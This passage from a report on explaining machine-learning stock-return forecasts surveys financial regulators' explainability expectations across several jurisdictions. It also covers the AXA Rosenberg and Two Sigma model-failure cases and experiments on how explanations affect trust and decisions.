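- There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

These criticisms are reasonable, but the list lumps together different methods. An exact Shapley value is a correct answer to a precise question, though a supervisor may have a different question in mind. The paper's claim that no one can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs is therefore too pessimistic. Several attributions are valid, and someone has to choose among them.

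Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that risk ratings make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. Firms usually have to apply stricter controls to riskier models, and a complex model in an important role is likely to get a high rating.

They propose allowing some exceptions. A firm could use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The firm would then need safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring and human oversight. It might also need an automatic circuit breaker that stops the model in extreme conditions. The law firm Freshfields similarly describes sound practice as basing the amount of human oversight partly on how explainable each use of AI is.

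A return stack could have trouble qualifying for such an exception. If its true Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than a readable model's, 20 years of returns are too few to distinguish that difference reliably from zero. If the two strategies have a correlation of 0.9, the difference would take about 80 years to reach twice its standard error. The exception suits credit models better, because lenders observe thousands of separate defaults and repayments.

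The proposals are stricter for models that determine a bank's regulatory capital, which it must hold to absorb losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI models only for certain risks and exposures, or applying a tougher output floor. Under the Basel III standards, risk-weighted assets calculated with a bank's own models must eventually be at least 72.5 percent of the figure given by the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. A floor of 85 percent, for example, would raise this to $85 billion, so the bank would gain less from using an opaque model.

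Capital rules concern possible losses, so a stack that only forecasts returns is not a capital model. The limits would matter if the bank used the same stack to estimate the risk of its trading positions.

The paper is a proposal and reflects its authors' views, not those of the Bank for International Settlements. It also warns that supervisors need training to understand the explanations firms submit. The Bank's innovation arm is working on Project Noor, which it announced in 2025, to give supervisors their own tools for examining financial firms' AI models, so that supervisors depend less on the firms' explanations.

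### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and systems that forecast stock returns are not on its high-risk list. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act's right to an explanation applies to decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on a high-risk system, so it does not entitle investors to an explanation of a fund's trades.

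A firm's regulatory position could change if it used a model for a different purpose. If a bank adapted its stacked model to predict which customers would repay a loan, the new system would be high-risk even if the code were nearly the same.

The algorithmic trading rules are more relevant to most return models. They come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and a 2017 regulation that sets out the details. They apply when a computer automatically decides whether to place an order, or decides its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. The rules are likely to cover a stack that sends orders directly to the market. They generally don't cover one that produces forecasts for a portfolio manager to consider, though they might cover the software that later executes the trades.

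An investment firm that trades this way must:

- test each algorithm before using it or changing it substantially, and have a person designated by senior management approve its use;
- set limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages it sends;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event;
- be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once;
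- assess and validate its systems every year.

Explanations of models are only a small part of what financial regulators ask for. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and national authorities can ask a firm to describe its strategies. A clear account of the stack's inputs, layers and limits would serve both purposes better than thousands of SHAP values.

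Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing guidance often leaves it unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. Retraining is a difficult case because an annual refit may alter every weight in a stack without changing any code. A firm could compare the old and new stacks' forecasts and orders, and treat the refit as a substantial change if the difference exceeds a limit it set in advance.

The European Securities and Markets Authority confirmed in a May 2024 statement that firms serving the public must still act in their clients' best interests when they use AI. Fund managers have separate duties under EU fund law, including keeping risk management independent of portfolio management. Banks face more direct demands if they use machine learning to calculate their capital requirements. In its revised guide of July 2025, the European Central Bank expects these models to be adequately explainable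 and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

### The United Kingdom

*The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms*, a 2024 summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, noted that the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) rules did not specifically address explainability. The FCA still prefers to apply its general rules to AI. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that FCA official Jessica Rusu told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator did not plan to introduce prescriptive AI rules. Her colleague David Geale stressed explainability and governance, particularly where a model's decisions affect consumers.

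The committee later recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. On 19 October, the FCA released *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices from its supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) identifies three main areas, with no separate one for explainability: the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

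O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports the regulator's concern that firms could depend too heavily on AI providers. A fund that buys forecasts or data from a vendor would need a plan for when the service fails, and attribution methods cannot provide one.

Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the findings reveal little about what the FCA expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn the FCA will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 companies. Both could be right, since a regulator can increase its scrutiny before making its expectations clear.

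The Consumer Duty requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, so it has little bearing on a quantitative hedge fund that serves only institutions. Where AI affects products, prices or communications for retail customers, WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to test its outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and to document the results. The senior managers regime applies more broadly. It makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business, so an executive responsible for investment management remains accountable for a bad trade made using a model.

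*AI in asset management*, by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, recommends board oversight, model validation and performance monitoring. It recommends explainability assessments only "where relevant", which leaves asset managers to decide how much to explain.

UK banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements follow the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 model-risk principles. These treat a lack of explainability as one source of model complexity, so a stacked model that is hard to explain is likely to need more validation than an easily explained one used for the same purpose.

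### Canada, Switzerland and international standards

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of its model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and explicitly covers AI and machine learning. Unlike SR 26-2, it applies to federally regulated institutions of all sizes, including insurers, although the controls depend on the institution and the risk of each model. Independent fund managers mostly answer to the provincial securities regulators instead.

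Canada has been more explicit than most countries about the need to understand models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the 2023 draft of OSFI's guideline E-23 expected validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand a model. In work with the Global Risk Institute, OSFI also said that the appropriate amount of explanation depends on what needs explaining, who the audience is, how important the use is and how complex the model is. For example, a portfolio manager might need to know which signals drive today's trades, while a validator needs to know how the stack behaves across the whole market.

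Switzerland's FINMA covers explainability in its guidance of December 2024, alongside data quality, testing, documentation and independent review. FINMA supervises fund managers as well as banks and insurers, so the guidance is relevant to investment models. It describes FINMA's observations and expectations but does not create new law. FINMA examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or the regulator. The firm had to understand what drives the application or how it behaves under different conditions, so that someone could judge whether the results were plausible and robust.

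The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate most of the world's securities markets, published a consultation report on AI in March 2025. It describes how firms use AI for trading, research and automated advice, and discusses risks from models and data, dependence on a few suppliers, and how people interact with AI. The report imposes no duties on firms. IOSCO's 2021 guidance for asset managers is closer to a set of requirements. It recommends that national regulators make senior managers responsible for AI, require continuous testing, and ensure that compliance and risk staff can understand and challenge the algorithms.

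According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested in 2025 guidance that insurers could use complex AI if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limits. Insurers could consider a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are inadequate.

Under one of the stricter rules, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates does not let a bank treat a vendor's model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available. A stacked return-forecasting model whose vendor keeps its workings secret could therefore pass in Japan but fail in the United Arab Emirates.

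### How far a SHAP report would go

For a return stack, a SHAP report would be useful evidence under several of these regimes, but it would not be enough on its own under any of them:

| Rule or guidance | Main demands | What a SHAP report contributes |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US banks) | Validation, independent challenge, monitoring | One kind of evidence that the design makes sense |
| Advisers Act (US funds) | Care, loyalty, compliance procedures | Supporting evidence, not required |
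| MiFID II (EU algorithmic trading) | Testing, order limits, ability to cancel orders | Very little |
| FCA rules (UK) | Responsible managers, good outcomes for retail clients | Help for managers who oversee the model |
| FINMA guidance (Switzerland) | Testing, documentation, plausible and robust results | The drivers of a forecast, but not its behaviour under other conditions |

The last row shows that attribution doesn't measure how the forecast would change if an input changed. For the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, volatility's attribution in the equally weighted stack is only 0.05, but raising the stock's volatility signal to 1 adds 0.15 percentage points to the forecast. For a stock with m = −1, the same change subtracts 0.25 points. The fund can answer FINMA's question about different conditions by running the stack with changed inputs and reporting the results.

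Limits on forecasts and positions can work without any explanation of the model's forecasts. For example, a rule that blocked monthly forecasts above 20 percent would have stopped a trade based on the apparent 109 percent forecast for Colgate-Palmolive in Demirbaga and Xu's study. A cap on the size of each position would also limit the loss from a wrong forecast that looked normal.

A firm that submits a SHAP report can make it easier to check by stating the baseline and how the method fills in absent predictors, and by explaining the whole stack rather than one base model. The report should also group close substitutes, such as different measures of momentum, and show how much the attributions vary when the firm retrains the stack with other random seeds. Without that range, a supervisor comparing this year's report with last year's could mistake an arbitrary change in the predictor rankings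 for a change in strategy.

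## Why investors and fund managers want explanations

The people who build, use and pay for return models have their own reasons to want explanations, even though regulators seldom require a fund to explain each forecast. They ask different questions, and they can answer only some of them with feature attribution.

CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) starts from the question "explainable to whom?" Its author, Cheryll-Ann Wilson, describes the needs of six groups for the institute, a global association of investment professionals:

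- Regulators and compliance officers need traceable documents and measures of fairness.
- Internal auditors compare the automated system with the way people would make the same decisions.
- Risk managers need scenario analysis and stress tests.
- Data scientists look for faults in the predictors and weigh accuracy against interpretability.
- Traders and portfolio managers want quick, visual explanations of changes in their positions.
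- Retail clients want short, plain reasons that they can act on.

A SHAP chart suits data scientists best and is of little use to a risk manager, who needs to know what would happen under different conditions. In its announcement of the study, CFA Institute (2025) also called for common standards for measuring the quality of explanations.

Wilson warns that people often trust AI output without examining it, and discusses an alternative, evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against several possibilities instead of recommending one. For the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, it could report that volatility is evidence against the stock in Model A (−0.1) and for it in Model B (0.2).

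### Four users and their questions

| User | Question | Most direct check | What the check may not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Has the model learned from an error or from future data? | Attribution to find suspicious predictors, then a review of dates and code | Faults spread thinly over many predictors |
| Portfolio manager | Should I override this forecast? | The stock's input data, and new forecasts with changed inputs | Whether the forecast will prove correct |
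| Risk officer | What could hurt the whole portfolio? | Exposures calculated from the positions, and stress tests | Dangers that nobody included in the tests |
| Client | Is this loss bad luck or a broken model? | Returns, exposures and a log of changes to the model | Often the question itself, for years |

Attribution helps the researcher most. If one predictor receives far more credit than expected, the researcher can delay its data by a month and retrain the model. A predictor that contained next month's return would lose nearly all its predictive power, while twelve-month momentum should lose only part. The test is not conclusive, because a real but short-lived signal, such as last month's return, also weakens quickly.

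A portfolio manager has good reason to override a forecast when they have relevant information that the model lacks. Suppose the stock in the example rose because another company offered to buy it at a fixed price. Its momentum is now of little use for predicting next month's return. Attribution shows that momentum contributes 0.6 percentage points of the 0.65 percent forecast, so the manager knows which input to examine. Running the stack again with m = 0 gives a forecast of −0.05 percent, which shows how much the forecast depends on momentum.

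To find out whether the manager's overrides improve returns, the fund has to record the original forecasts and compare the results, because explanations can't show this. If each override adds half a percentage point on average and monthly returns typically differ from their forecasts by 15 percentage points, the fund needs about 3,600 independent overrides before the average gain reaches twice its standard error.

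The risk officer needs to examine the portfolio instead of the forecasts. A fund can hold mostly oil companies even if its model has no industry predictor, because oil companies have had strong momentum. A SHAP chart would show the effect of momentum but not the concentration in oil companies, which would be visible in a list of holdings.

The client's question is the hardest to answer because two years of poor returns are only weak evidence that a model is broken. Suppose a working model has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a broken one has a ratio of zero. Over two years, the working model has a 24 percent chance of earning less than the risk-free rate, and the broken one has a 50 percent chance. A client who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model was broken should raise that estimate to only 19 percent after seeing it earn less than the risk-free rate. Dividing the loss among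 the predictors can show that momentum, for example, caused it, but not whether momentum will recover.

### What asset managers report

Industry commentary overstates the survey evidence that opacity holds back adoption. In Funds Europe's *The AI limitation that keeps investment leaders awake at night* (2026), Daniele Grassi, who heads the AI vendor Axyon AI, names the "black box" problem as one of three common worries, along with data quality and regulation. Grassi supports this with two figures from a survey by the investment consultant Mercer, but neither measures concern about explainability.

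Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February 2026. *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (Mercer, 2026) reports that 69 percent named data quality or access as a material barrier and 59 percent named regulatory or compliance concerns. Some of the regulatory concern may involve opaque models, but the announcement gives no separate figure for explainability.

The survey also covers AI in general, from tools that summarise documents to models that choose stocks. Fifty-five percent of the firms had integrated AI into at least one investment process, but only 5 percent let it make investment recommendations or trades with full or partial autonomy. At most firms, a person still makes the decision and may want a reason to accept or reject the output. Only 8 percent of the firms reported a measurable improvement in returns.

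Staffing may limit what firms can check. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* reports that 57 percent of managers have one to five full-time employees dedicated to developing, implementing or overseeing AI. A team of that size can produce SHAP charts automatically, but it may struggle to have its code reviewed by someone who did not write it.

### The AXA Rosenberg coding error

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a three-part automated system. One part rated companies on earnings and valuation, another estimated risk, and an optimiser combined the results into a portfolio. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) describes how the system failed after the firm introduced a new risk model in April 2007.

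Two programmers made a mistake in the code that linked the new risk model to the optimiser. Some risk estimates arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the optimiser did not convert them to the same scale. It therefore gave too little weight to common risks, such as those shared by all companies in an industry or country.

Suppose each stock has a stock-specific risk of 30 percent a year and an industry risk of 15 percent. In a portfolio of 100 equally weighted stocks from that industry, the stock-specific risks largely cancel, leaving 30/√100 = 3 percent. The industry risk does not cancel, so the portfolio's total risk is √(3² + 15²), or 15.3 percent. If the industry risk is entered as the decimal 0.15 and the optimiser treats it as 0.15 percent, it calculates a total of only 3.0 percent and greatly understates the risk of a large bet on one industry.

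The error affected a step after the return forecasts, so feature attributions for those forecasts, such as SHAP values, would have been the same with or without it. A test of the whole system could have revealed it. With the error in place, setting the common risks to zero and rebuilding the portfolios would have changed very little.

The simulations the firm ran before introducing the new risk model did not reveal the mistake, and nobody independent checked the programmers' code. An employee found it in June 2009 while comparing the model with its planned replacement, a form of benchmarking that needed no explanation method.

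Clients had already complained about the symptoms, poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, in effect asking whether they had been unlucky or the model was faulty. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) found that Rosenberg, the firm's chairman and the system's original programmer, told employees to keep the error quiet and delay fixing it. Only he and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code. When a director asked about the poor performance, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

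The firm blamed market volatility in its explanations to clients and did not disclose the error until April 2010, more than nine months after the employee found it. The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and caused about $217 million in losses. The firm and Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The agency recovered the full losses for clients and imposed $27.5 million in penalties. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* describes the cases as the first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

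The people who controlled the explanations were hiding the fault, so better explanation software would not have solved the second half of this problem. Clients needed exposures calculated by someone else, and the firm needed reviewers with access to the code and the authority to report what they found.

### The changed models at Two Sigma

A later case involves alleged unauthorised changes rather than a programming mistake. In September 2025, the SEC charged Jian Wu, a former model developer at the fund manager Two Sigma, with secretly manipulating at least 14 forecasting models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu presented the models' forecasts as unique while making the models effectively copy others at the firm. The changes allegedly caused certain clients at least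 $165 million in harm, which Two Sigma repaid.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also brought criminal charges. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the office alleges that Wu altered the models' parameters after the firm had approved them and that he tested the models on misleading data. The firm paid him about $23 million for the year. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, which had not been proven in court.

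A model that secretly copies another can distort a stack without producing a strange forecast. Suppose a fund averages Model A, Model B and a third model, whose developer has made it copy Model A. The fund believes that each model supplies a third of the forecast, but Model A has an effective weight of two-thirds. For the stock with m = 1 and v = 0.5, the forecast is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3, or 0.6 percent, which looks normal.

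If the fund had saved the SHAP values from the approved version, they could provide a clue by showing that the third model now used its predictors differently. But two simpler checks would be more reliable. The correlation between the models' forecasts would reveal the copy, and automatically comparing the parameters in use with the approved ones would reveal any unauthorised change, even one with little effect on the forecasts.

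At AXA Rosenberg, too few people could inspect the code. In a separate case, Two Sigma settled SEC charges in January 2025 that employees had recognised weaknesses in its models by March 2019 but the firm did not address them until August 2023. By the SEC's account, an employee could change approved models without permission. Access controls could have prevented such changes from reaching client portfolios.

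### Whether explanations improve decisions

When an experiment shows people a forecast and its explanation together, it is easy to credit the explanation with the forecast's benefit. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* avoided this by including a group that saw only the AI's prediction. The 2020 study found that the prediction made people's decisions more accurate, but that adding an explanation had no significant further effect.

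The experiment closest to stock forecasting is by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*. They analysed 734 decisions about buying or selling stocks by 184 people with little or no trading experience. Participants saw price charts and a random forest's prediction for the next week. Depending on the task, they also saw SHAP values as a coloured table, three similar past cases, a rule, or no explanation. They earned 50 pence for each correct decision.

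When the model was confident, SHAP values and rules led to more correct decisions than similar past cases did. This comparison is between types of explanation, so it does not establish that SHAP was better than the prediction alone. The experiment had only about 92 decisions for each combination of explanation and confidence level, so a difference between two combinations has to be at least roughly 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. Participants ranked the explanations as less helpful than both the charts and the prediction.

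Feature attribution had a less favourable result in a study of loan decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each. Feature-based explanations did not make decisions more accurate than the other conditions did. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to reach a different result, improved accuracy overall, although participants found them harder to understand.

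A return stack can also produce counterfactuals. With v = 0.5, the example stack's forecast is 0.7m − 0.05, so it turns negative if m falls below about 0.07. A manager can compare that threshold with what they know about the company. The loan results justify testing counterfactuals on fund managers, but they do not show that counterfactuals would improve investment decisions, where even good forecasts are often wrong.

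### Explanations and trust

In several experiments, explanations made people follow advice more often but did not make them better at recognising bad advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied 306 people deciding on loan applications. Letting them question an AI assistant about its predictions made them rely on it more, sometimes even when it was wrong.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot experiment on lending between individuals. Showing participants the expected result of each choice, such as the profit in dollars, made them rely more on the AI, especially when its recommendation was wrong. This matters for return forecasts because they are also predicted outcomes. A precise figure such as 0.65 percent can make a very uncertain forecast look dependable.

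Written explanations can have the same effect. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) tested a simplified automated adviser that recommended life-insurance plans in France. Feature-based explanations improved neither people's understanding nor their ability to rely on the advice only when appropriate, compared with no explanation. The more conversational, text-based versions increased trust, sometimes to the users' detriment.

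Explanations can also preserve trust after a failure. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people who received explanations based on features or accuracy lost less trust in an algorithm after it gave bad advice, and their use of it fell less. People who received explanations were also willing to pay more for the advice. A fund could see this as a benefit, since clients who leave after every unlucky month may miss later gains. But the same effect would keep clients invested in a broken model when they need a reason to leave or demand an investigation, as AXA Rosenberg's clients did.

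Explanations may affect trust less when people invest their own money. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,645 savings contracts at a leading French robo-advisor. Half the clients saw a chart showing how the typical investor at their recommended risk level compared on points such as investment horizon and attitude to risk. These clients accepted the recommendation 55.26 percent of the time, compared with 54.63 percent for clients who didn't see the chart.

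The difference of 0.63 percentage points has a 95 percent interval of roughly −2.2 to 3.5 points, so the trial rules out a large average effect. Device type was associated with a bigger difference, with the odds of accepting about 37 percent higher on phones than on computers. Many clients seem to have decided in advance how much risk they wanted. For example, among those without the chart who rejected a recommended level of 8, 74 percent chose level 10, an all-stock portfolio.

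The trial tested one kind of explanation, a chart that described a typical client at each risk level. The chart did not show how a particular client's answers had produced the recommendation. The trial measured acceptance, not whether clients ended up with suitable portfolios.

A human adviser may influence clients more than a chart does. In an experiment described by HEC Paris, 137 customers of a large German savings bank followed investment advice more closely when a banker had the final say over the AI's recommendation than when the advice came from the AI alone. Following advice more closely is useful only if the advice is good, and the banker's involvement did not necessarily reduce its quality.

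These experiments did not test professional fund managers. Professionals might use explanations better than the participants did, because they know the companies and the predictors, but they might also be better at finding a plausible story for any chart.

### Track records and risk limits

An investor could decide that a long, honest track record and strict risk limits are worth more than any explanation. Clients pay for returns after costs, and a limit on losses or positions works even when nobody understands what went wrong with the model. Mercer suggests that investors who hire fund managers ask about the main inputs and how a manager weighs performance against interpretability, as well as about overfitting, the use of future data in tests, and monitoring after launch.

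A track record takes a long time to become informative. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns for that ratio to reach twice its standard error. Luck also affects which records clients see. Among 100 fund managers with no skill, about two would have a Sharpe ratio above 1 over four years, and those two would have the most reason to advertise. To report a record honestly, a manager therefore has to include the strategies they closed.

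Even a long track record may come from a model that is no longer in use. AXA Rosenberg's returns before April 2007 came from a system without the coding error, so clients could not have used them to detect it. A stack that changes with every refit has a milder version of the same problem.

Risk limits are the stronger half of the argument, provided the fund does not calculate them with the model they are meant to control. A limit on AXA Rosenberg's estimated risk could have failed because faulty code left most of the danger out of the estimate. A cap on the percentage of the portfolio in each industry, measured directly from the holdings, would not have used that code. Position limits would offer less protection against a copied model, which can make unintended trades that are each within the limits.

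For most clients, independent exposure reports and limits are probably more useful than SHAP charts, which they cannot verify and may trust too much. Researchers inside the fund have more reason to want explanations. If attribution leads them to a misdated predictor before the model trades, they can correct it before clients lose money, rather than discovering it later from the track record.
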